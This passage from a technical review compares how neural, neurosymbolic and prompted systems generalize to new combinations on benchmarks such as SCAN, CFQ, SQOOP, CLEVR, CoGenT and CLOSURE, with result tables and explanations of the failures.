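Next, the researchers train a neural parser to score the possible derivations of a sentence. At test time, the system returns the query from the highest-scoring derivation if that query is valid. If the grammar has no valid derivation, T5 answers instead. The researchers supply the format of the rules and a definition of a valid query, but no word categories and no rules of English.

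The hybrid scored 100% on every SCAN split they tried. They also tested it on questions written by people, using GeoQuery, a small set of questions about US geography, and Spider, a collection of questions paired with queries in SQL, the standard database language. These questions aren't generated from known rules whose combinations can be counted, so they measured compound divergence on the queries alone, in splits they call TMCD.

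| Test | T5 alone | Grammar alone | Hybrid | Share the grammar answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer outputs | 14.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GeoQuery, standard | 92.9 | 76.8 | 92.9 | 80.2 |
| GeoQuery, new query templates | 87.0 | 61.9 | 88.8 | 64.5 |
| GeoQuery, longer questions | 39.1 | 37.4 | 52.2 | 43.3 |
| GeoQuery, TMCD | 54.3 | 41.1 | 56.6 | 43.7 |
| Spider, random | 82.0 | 1.3 | 81.8 | 1.5 |
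| Spider, TMCD | 60.9 | 0.5 | 60.8 | 0.6 |

*Percent, from Shaw and colleagues, with the 220-million-parameter T5.*

The grammar is usually right when it answers. On longer GeoQuery questions, it got 86.4% of its answers right, while T5 got only about 56% of the same questions right, judging by the scores in the table. This accounts for the hybrid's 13-point gain. On the TMCD split, the grammar got 94.1% of its answers right, but T5 already got about 89% of the same questions right, so the gain was only 2 points. The questions the grammar couldn't answer were hard for T5 too.

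On Spider, the grammar added nothing. SQL often spreads the translation of one phrase over several distant clauses, and most of the learned rules could only swap in a different table, column or value. The rules also match only exact words, so a rule for "towns" doesn't help with "municipalities".

Success on SCAN did not predict success on realistic language. CGPS beat T5 on SCAN's length split, 20.3% to 14.4%, but lost to it on longer GeoQuery questions, 9.3% to 39.1%. Shaw and colleagues could not run NeSS or LANE, the systems closest to the neurosymbolic claim, because NeSS's code was not yet public and LANE's was specialized to SCAN.

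### Tree operations inside a network

A more flexible design would keep the structure but avoid failing whenever no rule matches. Soulos, Conklin and colleagues (2024) try this with the Sparse Differentiable Tree Machine (sDTM) in *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree Operations*. The sDTM stores a tree as a list of vectors, each labeled with its position in the tree. It has three fixed operations: take the left branch, take the right branch, and join two trees under a new root. At each step, a transformer assigns weights to the operations and to the trees in memory, and the machine stores the weighted mixture as a new tree. The last tree is the answer. Because the system mixes operations instead of choosing one, ordinary training methods work, but the computation never becomes fully discrete, so the sDTM is a borderline case of symbolic structure.

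| Test | sDTM, best run | sDTM, mean | Transformer, best run | Grammar alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, word seen in one example | 99 | 51 | 8 | 100 |
| SCAN, word never seen | 99 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| SCAN, longer outputs | 75 | 34 | 7 | 100 |
| SCAN, new templates | 95 | 19 | 100 | 0 |
| SCAN, MCD | 3 | 2 | 2 | 100 |
| Program translation, new variable name | 61 | 43 | 3 | – |
| GeoQuery, standard | 73 | 68 | 88 | 76 |
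| GeoQuery, new templates | 20 | 16 | 79 | 62 |
| GeoQuery, longer questions | 20 | 19 | 26 | 37 or 26 |
| GeoQuery, TMCD | 36 | 35 | 40 | 41 |

*Percent, over five runs for sDTM. The grammar is the one from Shaw and colleagues.*

The machine's clearest advantage is with new words. In the program-translation task, the training programs use only the variable names x and y, and the test programs replace x with z. The transformer got 3% of these right. The machine probably does better because it separates a tree's shape from its contents, so it can move a vector regardless of which word the vector represents.

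Soulos and colleagues claim good results across the widest variety of shifts, and their best runs on SCAN support this. The means are much lower because some runs never learned the training data properly. The result for longer outputs also depends on a parser they wrote for SCAN's action sequences. Without it, the best run dropped from 75% to 6%. On GeoQuery, the only test with human questions, the machine did worse than the transformer on every split. GeoQuery has only about 500 training examples, and Soulos and colleagues caution against reading much into small differences there, but the gap on new templates was large, with the machine at 20% and the transformer at 79%.

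Shaw and colleagues reported that the grammar scored 37% on longer questions, but a later replication got 26%. If the lower figure is right, the hybrid's largest gain on human questions is probably smaller too.

### From SCAN to French adjectives

A design that does well on SCAN could still be useful in translation, where most sentences are natural and nobody expects a perfect grammar. In *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021) modified a transformer so it could learn to favor nearby words and reduce the influence of its attention layers. This raised its add-jump score from 3.4% to 43.0%. They then trained the same architecture from scratch on translation, so it used nothing learned from SCAN.

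On German–English, with plenty of training data, the change made almost no difference to BLEU, the standard translation score (34.66 with it and 34.64 without). Other variants that improved add-jump made translation slightly worse. On Nepali and Sinhala, with little training data, the modified network scored 3.6% to 13.1% higher in relative terms, but the scores stayed very low. English to Nepali, for example, rose from 4.43 to 5.01.

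Chaabouni and colleagues also built a French version of add-jump. Some French adjectives go before the noun and others after it. In the training data, the noun "solution" appeared with only one adjective, "permanent", which follows the noun. The models then had to translate "good solution", where the French adjective goes first. The plain transformer wrote "solution adéquate", which uses a different adjective and keeps the word order from training, while the modified transformer correctly wrote "bonne solution". Over 659 such sentences, the modified transformer produced the right noun and adjective 14% more often, again in relative terms.

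This is modest evidence that SCAN measures something relevant to real language when data are scarce. It doesn't support adding symbolic structure, since both changes adjust an ordinary neural network.

### Prompting, and where the scores stand

A prompted language model has the best CFQ score among these systems. In *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, Drozdov and colleagues extended least-to-most prompting, which had solved SCAN, to CFQ. A few fixed examples were enough for SCAN, but CFQ needs more because it has over 50 database relations and the same phrase can require different translations. For example, "a art director" (CFQ's grammar is imperfect) is a type of person in one question and a relation to a film in another.

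The method first prompts the model to parse the question into a tree. A matching procedure then searches a pool of 1,000 worked examples and picks 4 to 35 that cover as much of the tree as possible. Finally, the model translates a series of simpler questions, with its earlier answers included in the prompt, until it reaches the full question. Code-davinci-002 scored 95.0% on the MCD splits with this method. On a sample of 500 questions, it scored 94.4% with the full method, 87.2% with chain-of-thought prompting and 80.8% with plain examples.

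No executor takes part in writing the query, but people supplied a lot of structure by writing the parsing prompts, designing the matching procedure, and spending about an hour giving 52 database relations readable names. The renaming probably doesn't explain the result, since a T5 model retrained on the simplified data scored within one or two points of its published results. On COGS the same approach scored 99.2%, with 89 hand-picked examples and 28 fixed ones.

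| System | CFQ (MCD average) | What its designers added |
|---|---|---|
| CGPS | 7.1 | Separate paths for meaning and order |
| Transformer | 17.8 | Nothing |
| T5, 3 billion parameters | 49.5 | Pretraining |
| Same T5, rewritten queries | 83.9 | Pretraining, output format closer to English |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned (2026) | 81.1 | Pretraining |
| Same Llama, with reinforcement learning (2026) | 83.9 | Pretraining, reward for whole answers |
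| LeAR | 90.9 | Learned grammar-like structure |
| Code-davinci-002, prompted | 95.0 | Pretraining, parsing prompts, matched examples |

*Test accuracy in percent.*

The two T5 rows show how much the results depend on the form of the output. One rewriting of the output combines the four conditions about M0, M1, M2 and M3 into a single line, "{M0, M1} directed {M2, M3}", and a fixed script, which is a small piece of symbolic structure, turns the line back into a query. Furrer and colleagues gained only about one point from this rewriting, but later ones gained 34 points.

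The 2026 rows come from Fu and Liu, whose models did very badly on SCAN's length split. Both models did much better on CFQ, where Qwen-2.5-7B scored 78.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and up to 80.8% with reinforcement learning. On COGS the two models scored between 81% and 84%, less than a system would get by solving only the lexical categories. The fine-tuned models' mistakes often reproduced structures that were common in training. As with SCAN, scores from such small models are weak evidence about the strongest current ones.

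New structures remain the harder test. SLOG, a successor to COGS, adds 17 structural categories, including relative clauses and questions with words like "who" and "what". *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026) describes the difficulty as persistent. It works out which grammatical distinctions a learner would have to ignore to accept the new combinations in COGS, but it specifies those choices by hand, starts from the logical formulas instead of the sentences, and doesn't train a model to make predictions.

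## Neural module networks on unseen object pairs: SQOOP

The learned grammar that solved SCAN often could not answer questions written by people, because its rules matched only exact wording. Neural module networks are less rigid because only the plan that connects their small trained networks is symbolic. Jacob Andreas and colleagues introduced the design in 2016 for visual question answering, the task of answering questions about images. Their system parsed each question and assembled a network from reusable modules to answer it. If each module learns its function correctly, the system should be able to answer questions about new pairs of objects without further training.

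### Layout and parametrization

*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) defines a module network by two design choices, its layout and its parametrization. The layout is the number and type of modules and the connections between them. The parametrization is how the question's words set each module's weights, or roughly which word controls which module.

Bahdanau and colleagues used three modules to answer questions made of two objects and a relation, such as "A left of B". In their tree layout, module 1 receives the image and the word "A", module 2 receives the image and the word "B", and module 3 receives the relation and the outputs of the other two. The idea is that modules 1 and 2 may learn to locate objects, while module 3 learns to compare locations regardless of which objects they belong to. In their chain layout, each module receives the same word as in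 the tree layout, but only module 1 receives the image. Module 2 receives module 1's output, and module 3 receives module 2's.

All three modules have the same internal design, so none is built specifically to find objects or compare them. The researchers tried two designs, called Find and Residual. In Find modules, all words share the same image filters, and each word only scales the filters' outputs. In Residual modules, each word has its own complete set of filters. In both designs, a word sets up a module the same way wherever it appears in the question, so what the network learns about "A" as the first object also applies when "A" is the second.

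### The test

Bahdanau and colleagues built SQOOP (Spatial Queries On Object Pairs) to test whether such networks handle new object pairs. Each 64 × 64 pixel image shows five objects, drawn from the 26 letters and 10 digits, at random positions. Each yes-or-no question asks whether one object is left of, right of, above or below a different object, so there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 questions.

When the answer to "A left of B" is no, the image still contains both A and B, with A to the left of some other object and some other object to the left of B. A network therefore can't succeed by just checking whether A and B are present, or whether A is to the left of anything.

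The difficulty depends on k, the number of different right-hand objects each left-hand object is paired with in training. At k=1, for example, training questions that begin with "A" might always end with "B". Training then covers 36 × 4 × 1 = 144 questions, and the test covers the other 4,896. The training set has a million examples for every k, so at k=1 there are about 7,000 images for each question. Low scores at k=1 therefore come from too little variety in the questions rather than too few images.

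The k=1 test is harder than it looks because some objects never appear on the right in training. The researchers draw each object's right-hand partner at random, so a given object has about a 36% chance, (34/35)^35, of never being drawn. That is about 13 of the 36 objects in a typical training set. For those objects, the test requires the highest level of generalization on Hadley's scale, in which a word appears in a position it never had in training.

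### The tree works and the chain fails

With the tree layout and a hand-set parametrization, both module designs answered nearly every test question correctly, even at k=1. Bahdanau and colleagues compared them with four networks that have no question-specific layout. MAC, which works through the question in 12 steps and learns which words to attend to at each step, got 13.67% of the test questions wrong at k=1. FiLM, an ordinary image network that uses the question to rescale its features, got 34.73% wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. MAC and FiLM could learn the task, since both had error rates below 1% in the control condition, k=35, where training includes every question. The other two networks did not master it at any k.

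The chain has the same number of modules as the tree and the same hand-set parametrization, but at k=1 it did barely better than guessing. It still failed badly at k=18 but did well at k=35. Five chain networks trained separately at k=1 hardly agreed on the test questions, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.05 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Their answers to new pairs were close to random, so they had not all learned the same wrong rule.

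A likely reason is that module 2 in a chain receives information about the image only through module 1. If "A" always comes with "B" in training, module 1 can learn to pass on only the details that help with "B", which are useless when the question is about A and C. When the researchers gave every module direct access to the image, the chain's accuracy rose to about the level of MAC and FiLM. Dividing a network into modules therefore isn't enough, and the benefit here depended on what input each module received.

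MAC's error rate at k=1 varied widely between runs. In 3 of 15 runs it was about 0.5%, and in those runs one step focused on the first object word and another on the second. A network with no fixed layout can therefore find a solution that generalizes, but it doesn't do so reliably. Bahdanau and colleagues report that changing MAC's size did not significantly narrow its gap to the tree. However, a MAC with twice the width had an average error of 4.62%, with a standard deviation of 5.07 over five runs. With so few runs and so much variation, a larger MAC might well have closed most of the gap.

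### Can a network find the tree itself?

The researchers knew the form of the questions when they chose the tree, so they next tried to have the network learn part of this structure. In the first experiment, they still assigned words to modules by hand, but the network had to learn whether to use the tree or the chain. It averaged the two layouts' answers, weighted by a probability for each layout, and adjusted these probabilities during training. The outcome depended heavily on their starting values.

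| Starting probability of the tree | Residual, k=1 | Find, k=1 | Residual, k=18 | Find, k=18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31.89 | 47.54 | 3.99 | 5.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.64 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

*Test error in percent, averaged over five runs, from Bahdanau and colleagues.*

At k=1, the networks that started with a 10% chance of the tree layout ended at 8% with Residual modules and 0% with Find modules. Bahdanau and colleagues consider 10% a lucky start, because the number of possible layouts grows exponentially with question complexity.

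The table's 1.64% error rate at k=1 for the Residual network that started at 0.5 is misleading, because the network never settled on a layout and ended with a 56% probability on the tree. The tree was right about 99% of the time when tested separately, and the chain about 60%. The average of their predictions still came out right because the tree gave its answers high probability. If the tree gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, the average gives it at least 0.56 × 0.99, or about 0.55, even when the chain gives a wrong answer a probability of 1.

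The second experiment used a fixed tree, and each module learned how much weight to put on each of the three words. The error was 27.19% at k=1, worse than MAC's average, but it fell to 2.82% at k=2 and 0.16% at k=18. At k=2, nine of ten runs were almost perfect and the tenth had 26% error. MAC succeeded in only one of ten runs at k=2, so the fixed tree was still an advantage.

To see what separated good runs from bad ones, the researchers measured how cleanly modules 1 and 2 divided the object words between them:

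κ = min over w in {X, Y} of max over m in {1, 2} of α(m, w) / (1 − α(m, R))

X and Y are the object words, R is the relation, and α(m, w) is the weight module m puts on word w. Dividing by 1 − α(m, R) removes the effect of attention to the relation. If module 1 puts 0.6 on X and 0.4 on R, and module 2 puts 0.7 on Y and 0.3 on R, then κ is 1. If both modules attend only to X, then κ is 0. At k=1, the runs that generalized well had a high κ. At k=2, many runs did well with κ around 0.6, so a second partner for each object made up for considerable mixing of X and Y in the modules' attention.

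This comparison shows how much extra training data can replace the hand-set parametrization, as the earlier experiments with extra "jump" commands did for SCAN's rules. Going from k=1 to k=2 adds 144 training questions, which were usually enough for a network with the tree layout to learn which word should control which module.

### Why training does not favor the right layout

Training rewards a network for right answers on the training questions, and both layouts can supply those. If t is the probability of the tree, the network's probability for the correct answer is

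P = t × P_tree + (1 − t) × P_chain

Training adjusts t to increase log P, whose slope with respect to t is (P_tree − P_chain) / P. Once both layouts answer the training questions correctly, P_tree and P_chain are both close to 1, so the slope is close to 0 and t stops changing. The layouts differ only on pairs absent from training.

Before that point, t moves toward whichever layout fits the training data faster. A network that starts at t = 0.1 gets most of its feedback through the chain, so its modules adapt to that layout. The chain then fits sooner, and t falls further. The 2,592 training questions at k=18 are probably harder to fit without treating objects separately. This would explain why the networks that started at 0.5 all settled on the tree at k=18, while the Residual ones did not settle on either layout at k=1.

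The same reasoning applies to the words. When "A" always appears with "B" in training, a blend of the two words identifies the question as well as keeping them separate does, so training doesn't push the model to separate them. In the test, "A" appears with "C", and the module receives a blend that never occurred in training.

More images of the same questions would not help, because they would fit both solutions equally well. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) finds more broadly that, for models trained from scratch, the diversity of combinations matters and adding data alone is not enough. In SQOOP, a richer set of pairs or a built-in preference for the tree can help the model learn the solution that generalizes.

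### How finely to divide the network

Even with the right layout, designers have to decide how many separate modules to train. In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021) always supplied the correct layout and compared three options: a single module shared by all subtasks, one module per subtask, and one module per group of related subtasks, such as those involving color. They tried these options at all three stages of the network, in the encoder that turns the image into features, the modules in the middle, and the classifier that gives the answer.

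The main test used handwritten digits that varied in color, size and brightness, with 450 combinations, only some of which appeared in training. All the networks scored close to 100% on familiar combinations. On new ones, the grouped versions did best, by up to about 15 points. Most of the gain came from grouping the image encoder, which earlier module networks had usually shared across all subtasks. Training on ten times as many images of the same combinations did not raise the scores. Grouping the image encoder also helped a module network on a test from CLEVR, a set of questions about rendered scenes.

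D'Amario and colleagues also made SQOOP harder. In the original version, many different objects appear together in the training images even at k=1, and only the questions are restricted. Their version puts only the two objects from the question in each training image, so each object appears with just one other.

| Network | Five objects per image | Two objects per image |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, Residual modules | 99.96 | 88.5 |
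| Tree, Find modules | 99.8 | 84 |
| FiLM | 70 | 77 |
| MAC | 84 | 66 |

*Test accuracy in percent at the hardest setting, from D'Amario and colleagues.*

The tree networks still led, but their scores were no longer perfect. If A and B always appear together, a module given the word "A" can learn to look for either letter, or for the pair, and still help the network answer training questions. The layout determines which word each module receives, but not what the module learns to do with it, so part of the original perfect score came from the variety in the images. D'Amario and colleagues did not try grouped image encoders on SQOOP, so their best design might do better here.

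Bahdanau and colleagues also caution that these networks can't be compared directly with MAC and FiLM, because the module networks receive an ideal layout. This tree layout provides less information than a complete set of rules would, since it doesn't specify what a letter looks like or what "left of" means. SQOOP also has only one question form, so one layout works for every question. Varied questions need different layouts, and Bahdanau and colleagues note that two earlier systems needed several thousand correct layouts to train the part that predicts them.

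### When modules specialize

A module is reusable only if it has learned a single function, and several studies have examined when this happens. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) searched ordinary trained networks for subsets of weights that perform particular functions and found that these subsets did not tend to support compositional solutions.

In *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2023) mathematically analyzed deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyze exactly. Their datasets describe each object by reusable features, such as size, shape and color, and by a label unique to that object. Three two-valued features give eight objects. A network that relies on the unique labels has to be trained on all eight, while one that relies only on the features can learn the rule from three well-chosen objects. Four objects chosen at random are enough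 91% of the time.

They proved that an undivided network never relies on the features alone, whatever the dataset settings, because training ties the features and labels together. A network with separate modules for the two kinds of output has the same problem if each module still receives both kinds of input. Only a complete separation of inputs and outputs produces a fully systematic solution, and even a small leak of the wrong information spoils it. This result fits the blurred word weights at k=1. But the proof covers only linear networks and counts any influence of the labels as a failure. MAC is nonlinear, and some of its runs were nearly perfect on SQOOP without a fixed layout.

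Jarvis and colleagues also tested the idea on nonlinear networks that read three handwritten digits as a number up to 999. Each network had to name the digits one by one and also pick the whole number out of 1,000 options. The second task interfered with the first when the network had shared layers, but with two separate streams, the digit-by-digit answers generalized well to the test images. The researchers assigned the streams based on their knowledge of which outputs were compositional, and they leave open how a network could work this out itself.

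In *Discovering Modular Solutions that Generalize Compositionally*, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) asked instead what the training data must contain. In their setup, a teacher network creates tasks by mixing a few of its modules, and a student network sees only the tasks' inputs and outputs. They proved that, under three main conditions, a student that fits the training tasks perfectly will also solve tasks made from every other mixture of the modules.

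- Every module must appear in at least one training task.
- The training tasks must link all the modules together. If the tasks combine modules 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 5 and 6, the student can fail on 1 and 6, because nothing has shown it how the first three modules fit with the last three. A task that combines 3 and 4 solves this.
- The student must not have too much spare capacity. A student with more modules than there are training tasks could use one module per task and learn nothing reusable.

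The number of mixtures needed in training grows in proportion to the number of modules, while the number of possible mixtures grows exponentially. In practice, student networks needed a little spare capacity to learn at all, but too much made them perform worse. They also performed worse when a test task combined more modules than any training task had, much as networks trained on SCAN fail on commands longer than those in training.

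If each word in SQOOP counts as a module, the k=1 training set meets the first two conditions, because every object appears and the four relations link all the questions. The analogy is loose, but it suggests that the 144 questions contain enough information and the networks fail to use it. Schug and colleagues do not guarantee that ordinary training will find the modular solution, even when it is the best one.

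Correlated inputs make specialization even harder. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, trained pairs of small modules, giving each module its own handwritten digit. Each module had to recognize its digit and learn whether the other module's digit was odd or even. Even with about 11% of the possible connections between them, the modules were only weakly specialized. Specialization grew when the modules had few neurons or very few connections, and it disappeared when one digit strongly predicted the other. SQOOP at k=1 has the same kind of correlation, since the first object word always predicts the second.

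### Recent attempts to learn modularity

Bahdanau and colleagues concluded that networks may need explicit regularizers, meaning extra training pressures toward a particular kind of solution. Later work has tried several. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) uses a training penalty modeled on random noise, and reports that modular networks learned the component functions of artificial tasks up to a change of scale. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (2024) introduces a learning rule that recovers a task's true modules, and modular networks trained with it generalize better than an undivided network. Without the rule, the modular network did worse than the undivided one on one of the two tasks, because modular networks are hard to train. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*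 (2026) sends each input to a few groups of neurons. The groups come to respond to categories such as dogs or vehicles, and accuracy stays close to normal. They specialize by type of input, whereas SQOOP needs modules that do the same job for any object.

*Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks* (Willems, Sun and Schuller, 2026) tests a model called SyncNet on SQOOP. SyncNet's six modules divide the image among themselves and exchange messages. Each module has a phase, a changing internal state that works like a position in a rhythm, and messages pass most strongly between modules whose phases match. The model is not given a tree or an assignment of words to modules.

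SyncNet scored 72.9% at k=1, 81.1% at k=2 and 96.3% at k=4, 4 to 6 points ahead of the next-best network each time. The comparison included FiLM and a transformer, but not MAC or a module network. Every network scored nearly perfectly on new images of familiar pairs, so those scores could not be used to tell which one would generalize to unseen pairs.

The phases were not essential. A version that routed messages by content scored 72.5% at k=1, a difference within the noise. The division of the image mattered much more. When Willems and colleagues removed the component that lets each module learn to prefer particular regions, accuracy at k=1 fell to 50.0%, which is chance.

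Willems and colleagues left out module networks because these networks generalize well on SQOOP only when people supply both the layout and the parametrization. At k=1, SyncNet still gets 27.1% of the new pairs wrong, about the same as the 2018 network that was given the tree but had to learn which word controls which module.

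## Questions about rendered scenes: CLEVR

Every question in SQOOP had the same form, so one tree layout could serve them all. CLEVR has 90 question forms, so a system needs a different plan for each, and something has to write each plan. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) built *CLEVR* to show which steps of visual reasoning a system gets wrong.

CLEVR has 100,000 rendered images, each with three to ten objects. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, small or large, metal or rubber, and one of eight colors. The roughly one million questions ask a system to count objects, compare them or name a property, as in "How many objects are either small cylinders or metal things?" Software generated each question from a template, along with a short program that it ran on the true list of objects to get the answer. It also discarded some questions to even out the answers, so a system gains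 little by guessing from the wording. Johnson and colleagues warned that a hand-built system with explicit knowledge of the CLEVR world might do well on the test and still fail in real-world settings.

### One question through the pipeline

Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018) came close to building that system in *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (NS-VQA), but used learned networks for the two parts that are hardest to write by hand. A scene parser finds the objects in the image and lists each one's shape, size, color, material and position. A recurrent network, the translator, turns the question into a program. The executor, a set of Python functions, runs the program on the list.

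One of Johnson and colleagues' examples is "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" The scene has a small brown cube in front, a gray cylinder behind it and a large brown cube at the back. The scene parser should list three objects, and the translator should write seven steps:

1. *Scene* takes all three objects.
2. *Filter cylinder* keeps the gray cylinder.
3. *Unique* checks that exactly one object is left and passes it on.
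4. *Relate behind* finds everything behind the cylinder, which is the large brown cube.
5. *Filter cube* keeps the large brown cube.
6. *Unique* checks again that there is only one.
7. *Query color* returns "brown".

Both cubes are brown, so a system that ignored the cylinder would also answer "brown". With NS-VQA, anyone can read the program and see whether it ignores the cylinder. But if the scene parser lists the cylinder as a cube, step 2 finds nothing and step 3 fails. When a step can't use the previous step's output, NS-VQA picks a random answer of the right type.

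Yi and colleagues trained the scene parser on 4,000 images with every object labeled. They trained the translator first on 270 questions with correct programs, three for each question form, and then on questions with only answers, rewarding it whenever the executor's answer was right. NS-VQA scored 99.8%. MAC, the end-to-end network from the SQOOP comparison, scored 98.9% without any programs, and people scored 92.6%. With one program per form instead of three, NS-VQA's score fell to 74.4%.

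The executor has one function for each instruction in the language that generated the questions. Like the parser in the bead-stringing example, it contains the rules that produced the answers, so the near-perfect CLEVR score is weak evidence that symbolic structure helps in general. Unfamiliar inputs are a better test because the two learned parts can fail on them.

### Learning concepts from answers alone

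*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) introduced NS-CL, a system that removes most of the many labels NS-VQA needs. It learns from images, questions and answers, without being given programs or labels for color or shape. It still relies on an object detector trained on 4,000 images with a box around each object, and people wrote its program language and executor.

NS-CL has a small network for each attribute, such as shape, which turns an object into a vector. Each concept, such as "cube", is also a learned vector. The probability that an object is a cube is

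P(cube) = σ((s − γ) / τ)

where s is the cosine similarity between the object's shape vector and the "cube" vector, γ and τ are constants, and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. A filter step therefore gives each object a probability of being in the set, where NS-VQA either keeps or drops it. This lets the error in a wrong answer flow back through the executor and adjust the vision network. The translator has to choose a discrete program, so it learns by reinforcement, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Training starts with short questions about scenes with at most three objects. Mao and colleagues found this curriculum essential, as Liu and colleagues did with LANE on SCAN.

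With a tenth of the training images, NS-CL scored 98.9% on CLEVR and MAC scored 67.3%. In another test, the systems trained on short programs and scenes with fewer than six objects, then were tested on scenes and questions of any size, except for counts above six, which the rival systems couldn't express. NS-CL scored 98.8%, while two module networks fell from 98.8% to 91.9% and from 96.1% to 90.9%.

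*Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025) still presents this result as generalization to more complex scenes and questions. The result is good evidence about scenes but much weaker evidence about questions, because the translators in all three systems had already trained on the full dataset, including its long questions.

### New colors on familiar shapes: CoGenT

CoGenT, which Johnson and colleagues published with CLEVR, tests perception. In condition A, every cube is gray, blue, brown or yellow, and every cylinder is red, green, purple or cyan. Condition B swaps the two sets of colors. Spheres can have any color in both. Systems train on A and are tested on B, where the question forms are the same and only the pairing of color and shape is new. In condition A, a red object that isn't a sphere is always a cylinder. A network can therefore learn to tell cubes from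 cylinders by color, make no mistakes in training, and then call a red cube a cylinder in condition B.

The best network in the original study fell from 85% to 51% on questions about the color of cubes and cylinders, but its accuracy on spheres stayed about the same. NS-VQA's accuracy on all questions fell from 99.8% in A to 63.9% in B, the lowest B score of the five systems Yi and colleagues compared. FiLM, another end-to-end network from the SQOOP comparison, scored 78.8% in B.

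Yi and colleagues found the source of the failure by changing only the scene parser. When the network that recognizes shapes received gray-scale images, NS-VQA scored 98.4% on B without any training on B. With a scene parser trained on ordinary CLEVR images, where any shape can have any color, it scored 99.7%. The translator and executor had been working, and the scene parser caused nearly all of the 36-point drop.

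The gray-scale fix works because the designers knew that shape doesn't depend on color, which is what a system is supposed to learn in this test. NS-CL's result has a similar explanation. Mao and colleagues report that it also came to judge shape by color when it learned its concepts directly from condition A. It reached 98.9% on B only after they trained the attribute networks in advance and froze them.

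A separate scene parser is easier to fix, though. After training on 1,000 labeled images from B, with no new questions, NS-VQA scored 98.9% on B. Its score on A fell to 64.9%, so it had only exchanged one bias for the other, but when trained on images from both conditions it scored at least 99% on each. FiLM needed 3,000 images and 30,000 questions from B to reach 96.9% on B, and its score on A fell to 81.1%.

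*Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026) describes some later versions of the pipeline that reason over all the probabilities from the vision networks, whereas NS-VQA uses only the most likely reading of the scene. This should help when the vision network is unsure, but probably not when it confidently mistakes a red cube for a cylinder.

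By 2026, end-to-end systems were mostly ahead on CoGenT. *Disentanglement-Based Equivariant Learning for Compositional VQA* (2026) introduces DEAL, a transformer trained partly on artificial combinations, made by replacing some of one example's internal features with another's. The internal representation of the answer has to shift in proportion. DEAL scored 88.2% on B. The same transformer without the extra training objectives scored 84.3%, which beat NS-VQA and both module networks in the table.

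| System | Condition A | Condition B | Structure or extra help |
|---|---|---|---|
| NS-VQA | 99.8 | 63.9 | Programs, executor, labeled scenes |
| TbD | 98.8 | 75.4 | Module network, programs |
| MDETR | 99.8 | 76.7 | Pretraining on images and text |
| FiLM | 98.3 | 78.8 | None |
| TMN-Tree | 98.0 | 80.1 | Module network, programs |
| ViLT | 98.2 | 83.3 | Pretraining on images and text |
| LXMERT | 99.1 | 86.7 | Pretraining on images and text |
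| DEAL | 99.2 | 88.2 | Recombined features, pretrained detector |
| NS-VQA, shapes from gray-scale images | 99.6 | 98.4 | Color hidden from the shape network |
| NS-CL, frozen attribute networks | 98.8 | 98.9 | Attributes learned in advance |
| NS-VQA, parser from ordinary CLEVR | 99.8 | 99.7 | Training images with every pairing |

*Test accuracy in percent, for systems that saw no questions from condition B.*

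### Familiar phrases in new places: CLOSURE

*CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) keeps CLEVR's images and changes the questions, so it tests the translator. CLEVR uses phrases like "the same size as the brown cube" only in some kinds of question. For example, a question may ask for the color of "another cube that is the same size as the brown cube", but no question compares that cube with a second object. CLOSURE has seven tests that put such phrases into new positions, with 3,600 questions in each. One question asks whether a rubber object that is the same size as the gray cylinder is also the same color as a small shiny block.

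In this study, the translator was the only learned part of NS-VQA, so its errors can't have come from misread images. It had trained on all 700,000 CLEVR training questions with their correct programs, and it scored 100% on the CLEVR questions closest to each test.

| Where the "same as" phrase appears | NS-VQA | MAC | FiLM | Older modules, correct programs | Vector modules, correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
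| Around a spatial phrase | 98.3 | 99.0 | 93.4 | 98.1 | 98.5 |
| Inside a spatial phrase | 97.3 | 76.8 | 62.0 | 79.3 | 98.7 |
| In a comparison | 96.1 | 65.3 | 66.2 | 90.7 | 98.5 |
| In a comparison with a spatial phrase | 95.4 | 66.2 | 65.8 | 91.2 | 98.4 |
| After "or" | 69.5 | 75.2 | 34.4 | 44.8 | 91.5 |
| After "or", with a spatial phrase | 50.4 | 70.4 | 35.2 | 47.9 | 88.6 |
| After "and", with a spatial phrase | 33.3 | 63.7 | 41.4 | 64.9 | 86.3 |
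| Average | 77.2 | 73.8 | 56.9 | 73.8 | 94.4 |

*Test accuracy in percent, averaged over five or ten runs, from Bahdanau and colleagues' CLOSURE study.*

NS-VQA scored far above MAC on three tests and well below it on the two hardest. A typical question from the "and" test asks for the color of the one object that is both left of the red cylinder and the same size as the red block. The correct program finds everything left of the red cylinder, finds everything the same size as the red block, and takes the overlap. In CLEVR, "and" only joins two spatial phrases, so the translator had seen "and", "left of" and "the same size as" thousands of times but never in this arrangement. It usually wrote a wrong program, which the executor then ran as written. The translator is the same type of recurrent network that failed on SCAN, and Bahdanau and colleagues point to the same weakness. The translator's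 scores also varied widely between training runs on the same data, with a standard deviation of 28 points on the simpler "or" test.

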